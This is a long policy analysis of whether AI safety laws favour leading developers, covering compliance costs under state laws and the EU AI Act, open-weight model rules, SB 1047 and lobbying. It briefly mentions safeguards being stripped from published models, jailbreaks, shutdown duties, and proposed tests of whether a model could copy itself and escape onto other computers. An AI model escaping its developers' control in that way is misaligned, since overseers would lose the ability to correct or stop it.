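Market leaders outside technology have supported American safety laws against hazards that were beyond reasonable doubt, as two cases show. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes smoked in the country, backed the tobacco law of 2009, when cigarettes were killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. The law restricted advertising, which a new brand needs more than Marlboro does, and required official authorisation before most new tobacco products could be sold. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", although the large ones survived it. In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toymaker, recalled toys with lead paint, which can permanently damage children's brains. The recalls helped to prompt a 2008 law that made toy testing compulsory. Mattel supported compulsory testing and then obtained permission to use its own laboratories,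 while small workshops had to pay outside ones for each type of toy. After the workshops protested that the cost would ruin them, Congress eased the testing rules for small-batch makers in 2011.

| Rule | Was the danger real? | Did the leader seek the rule? | Did it keep rivals out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's ban and protective boxes | Possible, but without proven damage | Yes, AT&T wrote it | Largely, until the boxes let some in |
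| Part 68 registration | The same danger | No, AT&T opposed it | No, competitors gained ground |
| Facebook's Section 230 proposal | Yes | Yes | It never became law |
| Tobacco law of 2009 | Yes, on a vast scale | Yes | It hindered new products, but large rivals survived |
| Toy-testing law of 2008 | Yes | Yes | It burdened small makers until Congress eased it |

The answer to one of the three questions does not settle the others. Philip Morris obtained rules that made it harder for challengers to compete, but cigarettes were still deadly, so dismissing the danger because the market leader supported the law would have been a serious mistake. AT&T used a real engineering problem to defend a restriction that the problem did not require.

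The cases also suggest that governments can often protect the public without protecting the leading company from competitors. The FCC kept the goal of a safe network but no longer let AT&T choose the equipment. Congress kept the limits on lead in toys but reduced the testing burden on the smallest makers. Both corrections came after some competitors had left the market, and both depended on someone outside the leading company being able to judge which precautions were necessary.

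People remember these examples because competitors complained, so the examples cannot show how often market leaders misuse safety claims. If a dominant company supported a sensible rule that harmed nobody, people would not sue over it or give the law a nickname.

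## What do AI safety laws cost, and which developers have to pay?

Congress had to ease the toy-testing law because it covered even the smallest workshops. California, New York and Illinois have largely avoided that problem with AI by reserving most duties for developers that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million a year. The European Union's AI Act has no minimum revenue, so it also applies to much smaller companies.

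### Whom the laws cover

The three state laws deal with catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a biological attack planned with a model's expert help and a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition.

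The statutes also define a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The EU puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and more on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

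| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | All providers; extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Safety framework, risk report with each new model, summaries of internal risk assessments | Same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Higher tier: testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
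| Frontier developers with less revenue | Short report on each model, incident reports | Same | Same | No revenue threshold |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
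| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; models already on sale before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 |

The safety framework takes the most work under the state laws. It must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The developer must follow its own framework, review it every year and explain important changes within 30 days. According to the New York text, the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily. The text also accepts the "system cards" they release with new models, if these contain the required information. The major developers therefore have little new to write, while a newcomer has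 to start from scratch. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs describes this kind of advantage.

Frontier developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue have much lighter duties. When they report on a new model, they have to include only basic facts, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must publish this information on their website, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They must also report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties in the New York and Illinois texts apply only to large developers.

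The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. A small laboratory owned by a large corporation gets no exemption, and a retailer with $50 billion in sales would face the full duties as soon as it trained its first frontier model. So the test exempts small independent challengers, but it covers rich companies whether or not they already lead the AI market.

Illinois stands out most for its yearly audit, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see the unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the framework and disclosure rules and how well its internal controls work, but does not have to certify that the model is safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A company that crosses the revenue threshold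 after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty begins. In the version the state Senate passed, the duty to publish a framework also begins only in 2028, although large developers must register from January 2027.

### The European rules after the 2026 changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August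 2* (2026).

For a year these duties carried no penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The guide to the amendments adds that the Commission's AI Office can also charge up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily revenue for each day a breach continues.

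The European fine could hurt small developers most, because its maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of revenue, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with revenue of €500 million or less. A developer with €100 million in revenue could in theory be fined 15 per cent of it, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Under Article 99 of the Act, small companies face the lower of the two maximums, and the 2026 amendments extended this concession to somewhat larger companies. But the Commission fines model providers under a different article, Article 101. The amendments also simplified some documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

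American fines are small by comparison. A first penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion. If compliance cost several million dollars a year, a large developer that did not mind the bad publicity might find it cheaper to pay the occasional fine.

### What compliance costs

No official or independent study reliably estimates what any of these laws costs a frontier developer. The estimates people quote are for other rules or based on weak methods.

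The best-known figures come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act. It estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the law, drew on the same background research and estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small company with one high-risk system up to €400,000. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the background research, objected that the higher figures assumed a company with no existing quality controls.

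Whichever side was right, neither estimate covers general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during the negotiations, after the Commission had finished its assessment.

Official figures for the state laws don't show how much developers will have to pay. California's fiscal committees estimate what a bill will cost public agencies, not companies. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the new system, but neither law specifies an amount.

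In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, gave AI models the text of several bills and asked them to estimate the work involved, as a compliance officer would. For an early version of the RAISE Act, the estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost roughly $160,000 to $420,000. These are AI models' guesses about a bill that later changed, so they give at most an order of magnitude for the paperwork.

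Mistral's actual compliance team of five is better evidence. If each member costs €150,000 a year, the team costs €750,000, or 0.075 per cent of the €1 billion that Mistral planned to spend on research and development in 2026. That figure is too high for AI law alone, because the team also deals with data protection and copyright, but it probably leaves out the engineers who test the models.

The Illinois audit is the hardest cost to estimate, since nobody has yet carried one out. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it "a significant new obligation". Low forecasts may prove wrong, as one appears to have done for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That American law, passed after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, required listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have auditors check the assessment.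 The Securities and Exchange Commission expected companies to spend an average of about $91,000 a year on their own part of this work. In 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, surveyed 217 mostly large companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the official one excluded auditors' fees and covered smaller companies too. Still, the gap is very large, and AI auditors will have fewer established standards to work from than accountants had.

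### An illustration

Suppose that complying fully with all three state laws costs every large developer $5 million a year, including staff, legal advice, regulators' fees and the audit. This number is invented and far above Rinehart's estimate for the paperwork alone.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $490 million (below the threshold) | Close to nothing | About 0% |
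| Just over $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1 billion | $5 million | 0.5% |
| $5 billion | $5 million | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025% |

The company just above the threshold, which may well be a growing challenger, pays forty times as large a share as the company with $20 billion. Trebbi and colleagues' findings on middle-sized American firms are consistent with this.

The jump in costs at the threshold could discourage growth. A company that grew from $490 million to $510 million would add $20 million in revenue and $5 million in costs. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, regulators kept postponing the rules on internal controls for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some of these companies stayed small to keep qualifying for the delay, for example by investing less and paying out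 more cash to shareholders.

A successful AI company is less likely to do this, because it would give up far more than it saved. If its revenue doubled every year, the compliance cost would fall from 1 per cent of revenue to 0.25 per cent within two years. A company growing by 10 per cent a year would need more than seven years to halve that share. The threshold therefore matters most for a moderately successful developer, perhaps one that serves a single country or industry.

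Legislators could reduce the jump in costs at the threshold by dividing the regulators' costs in proportion to developers' revenue. New York and Illinois both charge each large developer a "pro rata" share, but neither specifies what the share is proportional to. If an office cost $4 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold. If they paid in proportion to revenue instead, the smallest would pay a small fraction of that.

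### Compared with the price of a frontier model

Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is expensive. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used to train models, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If each hour costs $2 to rent, the computing costs almost $140 million, excluding failed experiments, data and salaries. Newer chips do the same work for less. But the estimate is close to the cost threshold in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which covered models above 10²⁶ operations only if the computing had also cost more than $100 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

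The leading models cost much more. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs for the models they studied most closely. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had tried to recruit some OpenAI employees with signing bonuses of $100 million, each enough to pay for the imagined compliance programme for twenty years.

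Developers also need data centres, which they can build or rent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Mistral's plans are smaller, but in February 2026 it said it would invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden.

Compared with these sums, a cost of $5 million a year is unlikely to decide whether anyone enters the frontier market. This supports the doubt of the economist Wei and colleagues interviewed. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be about a third of the price of the cheapest training run the state laws cover.

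The comparison would be misleading for a company that trains models cheaply. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. A compliance bill of $5 million would nearly have doubled that. But the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 3 per cent of the American threshold and a third of the European one for systemic risk. For now, then, the kind of developer that could least afford the heaviest duties is exempt from them.

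Compliance can also slow a developer down. A start-up with a few safety researchers may have to take them off other work to write the framework and answer the auditor's questions. No published study measures what these delays cost under any of the four laws.

### Where Mistral falls

Mistral has the most to do under the European law, which applies to every general-purpose model it sells in the EU. Epoch AI estimated that training Mistral Large 2, a model from July 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that estimate is right, the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk, and Mistral must meet the extra duties that Cédric O told the French parliamentary committee were "not a problem" for it.

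The American laws also apply to foreign companies. New York's covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. But the French developer Mistral almost certainly had none of the main duties under California's law in 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in February that Mistral's revenue was running at about $400 million a year, so it had earned less than the law's $500 million threshold in 2025. Mistral Large 2 was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so it did not trigger the lighter duties either.

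That could change in 2027. Mensch expected Mistral's revenue to pass €1 billion in 2026. If it did, and Mistral also trains a model above the computing threshold, the three states will treat the company as a large frontier developer. Mistral would then be one of the smallest companies with the full set of duties. At the hypothetical cost of $5 million, it would spend less than half a per cent of its revenue on them.

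Mistral's complaint that safety rules favour American competitors is therefore more true of the EU's law than of the American ones. European legislators set a threshold low enough to cover Mistral, a local challenger, while the American states have so far set theirs too high to cover it. Mistral would eventually have to cross the American computing threshold, however, to keep its promise of catching up with the leaders.

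### How the burden could grow

Critics can still object that today's thresholds and duties may not last, since legislators can lower a threshold once a law is in place. Which developers are covered also depends heavily on a law's wording. The earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, an amount a start-up could easily spend.

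New York then moved in the opposite direction, replacing a test based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue threshold and cutting the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the state could still add new duties. Its oversight office may require additional reports without a new vote, and must recommend updates to the law in its yearly report. Governor Kathy Hochul has suggested that the state could also look into an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A bill in Congress would require the developers it covers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems.

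A threshold can also become stricter as computing gets cheaper, because the laws fix the number of operations. If the price per operation fell by a quarter each year, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $33 million in five years. Many more companies could then afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. In the United States the revenue test would still exempt most of them from the main duties, but the EU has no revenue test. The Commission can raise its threshold as technology changes, and it can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

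Customers may impose the same requirements on smaller firms through contracts. A bank that buys an AI model from a start-up might demand the safety framework and independent audit that it gets from the start-up's larger competitors. Many American companies already buy software only from suppliers that have passed SOC 2, a voluntary computer security audit. Customers might well make such demands without an AI law, and nobody has measured how often a law prompts them. The EU's rules also help small firms by requiring developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, which a start-up might otherwise be too unimportant to get.

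Industry and the White House complain more often about the number of state laws, but lawyers disagree about how much the laws differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model taking shape among the states. The texts of the laws support the second view. Their definitions, thresholds and requirements for the framework are nearly identical, so a company can use one document in California, New York and Illinois. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the reporting deadlines among the main differences.

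The remaining differences between the state laws add costs. New York requires a new registration every two years and Illinois every year, each with its own fee, and only Illinois requires an audit. If 20 more states passed similar laws and each added $250,000 in fees and legal work, the extra $5 million would double the cost in the illustration. These costs would be mostly fixed, so they would again be hardest on companies just above the threshold. A single federal law could avoid them. New York may accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own incident reports. Illinois would accept them in place of its whole law, but only if they also required independent audits.

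A licensing system would be a far greater barrier than any of the four laws. New York and Illinois already forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration and payment. Unlike a licensing system, however, these laws do not let the regulator refuse a registration because it considers the model unsafe. The EU goes further by letting the Commission evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a developer there does not need permission before releasing a model.

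If developers need a licence to release a model, waiting for approval could easily become the largest cost. Suppose a challenger expects a new model to bring in $200 million a year, and approval takes six months. The challenger loses $100 million, twenty times the yearly compliance cost in the illustration. A leading company might lose more in total, but it could keep selling its existing models while it waited.

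## Could safety rules shut out open-weight models?

A slow licensing process costs a developer money, which a rich challenger can afford to lose. A law requiring developers to control copies that other people have downloaded would be worse for open-weight developers, because no amount of money would make that possible. They would have to stop publishing weights or keep their models below the law's threshold.

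Such a rule could benefit a closed incumbent more than one that only imposed ordinary compliance costs. In the worked example of fixed costs, the incumbent earned 40 when it had to share the market. If complying cost it 5 and its only possible rival could not comply at all, it would earn 95, more than under any rule that cost both firms the same. In practice, an open-weight developer could survive by selling access to models on its own servers, as Mistral already does with some models. But it would lose much of what sets it apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that build on free models would lose their supply.

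### Duties that depend on control

OpenAI could easily comply with a rule requiring it to be able to shut down its strongest models, because it controls the servers they run on. Copies of an open-weight model run on computers the developer doesn't know about. Building a kill switch into the download would hardly help, since anyone who can edit the model and the software around it can remove the switch. Developers of open-weight models could therefore meet a shutdown rule only if it covered just the copies they run themselves. The "kill switch" that Governor Hochul has suggested for New York would raise the same problem.

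Liability for modified copies is a difficult issue because modifying a model takes so little data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), cites OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 extra training examples. That is roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Few companies would publish weights if they were liable for whatever anyone did with an altered copy. A duty to take reasonable care before release is much milder, though developers would still have to test what happens when someone tries to remove the safeguards.

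A duty to monitor users also works only if the developer hosts the model. OpenAI can notice that a customer keeps asking for help with malicious software, and close the account. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use downloaded copies, but many people run them on rented computers, so a government could make the cloud company check its customers instead. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Centre for European Policy Studies, proposes duties for the websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Both approaches would let developers keep publishing weights, but neither would reach someone who already has a copy at home. Checks by cloud companies would also give more power to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud companies.

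A law could also forbid the release of weights above some level of capability, or forbid the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk. The second rule doesn't single out open-weight models, but it could forbid one while allowing a closed model with the same capabilities. Suppose two developers each have a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, and each trains it to refuse. The closed developer can argue that the refusals, its monitoring and its power to withdraw the model keep the risk acceptable. The open-weight developer has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals.

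### How California rewrote SB 1047

California nearly enacted several of these duties in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. The California Legislature changed the bill a great deal between the first version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and the one it passed in August, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

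| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the possession of "a person" | Only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Who answers for a modified copy | The original developer | The person who modified it, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million |
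| Release | "Refrain from" release if an unreasonable risk remains | "Shall not" release if there is an unreasonable risk |
| Remedies | Could include deleting the weights | Injunctions, damages and fines, with no mention of deletion |

Read literally, the February shutdown duty covered every copy of a model, anywhere. A model was exempt if its developer could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, including any that others might add by modifying it, so the developer of a harmless open-weight model could have complied. For a model that might be dangerous, publishing the weights would have made compliance impossible.

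The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could be liable for uses they couldn't control. In June legislators excluded modified copies outside the developer's control, and the committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". But the June wording still applied to "a covered model" whether or not the developer controlled it. Legislators later limited that wording to models within the developer's control.

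Liability proved harder to fix. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a copy that someone else had trained further with almost a third of the original computing power. The final bill required only reasonable care, and it did not count harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. The original developer apparently stayed responsible for cheaper modifications, but the bill defined a modified copy so badly that this is uncertain. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted liability to users, so an open-weight developer could not have protected itself through its licence. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, which would be $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train.

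The final bill would probably not have shut out any open-weight model that existed in 2024, since the staff estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the threshold. A developer that could spend $100 million on one training run was also not a small entrant. The greater danger to competition was to companies that built on open-weight models. If Meta had decided that a future Llama was too risky to publish under this law, every start-up that relied on free Llama models would have had to find an alternative.

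Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then leave out the bill's shutdown duty, its ban on risky releases, and its identity checks on customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. An open-weight developer can write and publish a safety framework just as a closed one can.

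The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they are classified as a systemic risk. Developers of those models must report serious incidents, even though they may learn of them only from the news.

### Why released weights are a special risk

The facts that make these rules hard to obey are also the best reason for having them. In a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, Republican chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar write that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from a published model.

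Their main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An American developer has a commercial reason to emphasise what Chinese models can do. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, also found Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

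The chairs also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use such models, but it doesn't show that the break-ins would have failed without one.

Closed models can also be misused, because users find "jailbreaks", or ways to get round a model's refusals. But the developer can then fix a hosted model or take it offline. By contrast, when Italy banned DeepSeek's app in January 2025, the weights remained available to download, as CEPS points out.

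Publishing weights has safety benefits too. Independent experts can examine the model, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. These benefits are large for an ordinary model, but they are a weaker argument for publishing one that can attack banks, since a developer could let selected experts inspect it privately.

CEPS argues that defenders gain time when open models lag behind closed ones. If a closed developer finds that its model can break into common software, it can share the model with defenders, who then fix the flaws before an open-weight equivalent appears. Anthropic did this with Mythos. The early recipients included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access, so the arrangement can protect the public and still favour large companies.

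### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the gap range from about three to seven months. In testimony to Congress, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 (Mahmood (2026)). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open-weight model at the time, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

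The gap seems wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found little sign that the gap had collapsed. The House chairs write that the assumption of a six-month lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity, but their own example came five months after Mythos Preview. All these figures leave out models that the leading developers have kept entirely to themselves.

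A short gap between closed and open-weight models gives closed developers a stronger commercial reason to want open-weight models restricted, and gives defenders less time to prepare. But a law that stopped only American and European developers from publishing weights would now do little for public safety, because people could still download a stronger Chinese model, and it would mainly hurt companies such as Mistral. A closed developer that asked for such a law would deserve suspicion, unless a Western company was about to publish a model that Chinese developers could not yet match.

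### Who would gain from restrictions on Chinese models?

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to restrict Chinese models, in a submission on the government's planned AI strategy. It called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. A spokesperson then told the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to stop people from using models like DeepSeek, and that the aim was to give more countries access to American computing power if their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology. Even on that reading, the proposal would have helped American suppliers.

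The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of restricting open-weight models. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026), the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit such models, but most of Silicon Valley was opposed.

Garbarino and Moolenaar proposed something narrower in November, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and have the United States build its own open-weight models. They compare the Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American telephone carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

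Their investigation shows how much American companies now rely on these models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, running on servers in the United States, to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so the immediate harm from a wider ban would fall on American users of the models.

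Some of those users compete with the leading AI companies. Anysphere, which the committees also investigated, makes Cursor, a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. Cheap Chinese models make Anysphere less dependent on its competitors' models. A general ban would raise its costs and probably shift some of its spending to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The chairs consulted frontier developers during the investigation, but their proposals don't seem designed to favor developers of closed models. The American open-weight models they want would compete with closed ones, and most businesses could keep using Chinese models in the meantime. The chairs acknowledge that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading ones. OpenAI could benefit whether buyers choose open or closed models, because it has published open-weight models since August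 2025. Mistral could also benefit, as one of the few suppliers of open weights outside China, unless buyers had to choose American models.

### The order that hurt Anthropic

A restriction can also hurt a leading company. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. The government issued the order as an export control on national security grounds, citing a claimed jailbreak. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, probably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

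Foreign governments saw the risk of depending on another country's AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a British member of parliament's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. French politicians compared AI to infrastructure that a foreign power could unplug.

Mistral had warned of this for years. In 2025 Mensch said that a country should not let another country have the power to turn its AI on or off. Mistral could now tell customers that no foreign government could switch off open-weight models running on their own computers. Mistral was valued at about €11.7 billion before the order, according to The Next Web, and the September funding round nearly doubled that. Nobody has shown how much of the increase came from the order, and investors may have had other reasons.

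The order also didn't improve Mistral's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, who said Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build competing models and wanted it to secure access through contracts and trade policy instead.

The government's order could work only because Anthropic had kept control of its models. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have achieved almost nothing, which supports the safety case against releasing the most dangerous models. Mistral's customers want models that the developer can't control in this way, because that protects them from the US government.

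The order is an imperfect test of the entrenchment claim because it was an emergency measure against one company and Anthropic had not asked for it. But Anthropic had warned that Mythos carried unprecedented cybersecurity risks, and a company that warns about its own product cannot be sure the government will respond with a rule that mainly burdens its competitors.

### Openness as a way to keep customers

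Economic theory suggests that the relationship between openness and competition is less simple than the debate usually assumes, which is that open models help challengers and closed models help incumbents. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; latest version November 2026) models an incumbent developer that chooses both its fee and how open to be. Openness in the paper ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. A customer adapts the incumbent's model for its own product, and later a new developer offers a competing model.

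Openness affects the incumbent in two ways. It makes the model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more and gains experience that applies only to that model. But published tools and methods also make it easier to adapt the newcomer's model. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how much the customer's experience is worth:

- If experience matters little, the incumbent opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later.
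- If it matters more, the incumbent keeps the fee high but restricts openness, which makes switching harder.
- If it matters a great deal, the incumbent cuts the fee and becomes more open again, though not fully. The customer then builds up so much experience that it stays.

In the last case, a cheap and fairly open model protects the incumbent against the newcomer. A rule requiring full openness can then reduce overall welfare. The incumbent can no longer keep the customer later, so it charges a higher fee at the start, and the customer may invest less in adapting the model. Welfare falls if the loss from lower investment outweighs the later benefit of easier switching. The problem can disappear if the customer can take its experience to another model.

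Xu and colleagues' model has only one customer, and they did not analyse a ban on publishing weights, so it is not evidence of how a safety rule would affect competition. It is consistent with part of the House chairs' complaint, that China gives AI models away to make other countries depend on them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. Some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that developers have begun to charge companies that depend on their models.

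A developer can also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Meta made the Llama models widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should rely on companies to keep publishing open-weight models. Start-ups that depend on free weights could lose them even without government restrictions.

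## What rules have the leading AI companies lobbied for?

In 2023 OpenAI asked for a licensing system, which would be a much higher barrier to newcomers than any AI law now in force. On 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and could withdraw the licence of a company that failed to meet them. Independent experts would carry out audits. At the same hearing Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

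Altman's testimony is the best evidence for the first premise of the entrenchment claim, that the leading companies use their warnings to seek regulation. But he also asked that any new law let smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers keep innovating. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, treats this as an appeal to the American ideal of small business, and points out that large technology companies often buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders. Whatever Altman's reasons, an exemption would have made the licence a weaker barrier. OpenAI wrote a week later that projects below a high threshold of capability should not need licences or audits. A challenger would still have needed a licence once its projects passed that threshold.

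Microsoft went further that month, proposing licences for both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft owns one of the world's largest networks of data centres, so its proposal could have protected its business better than Altman's plan would have protected OpenAI's.

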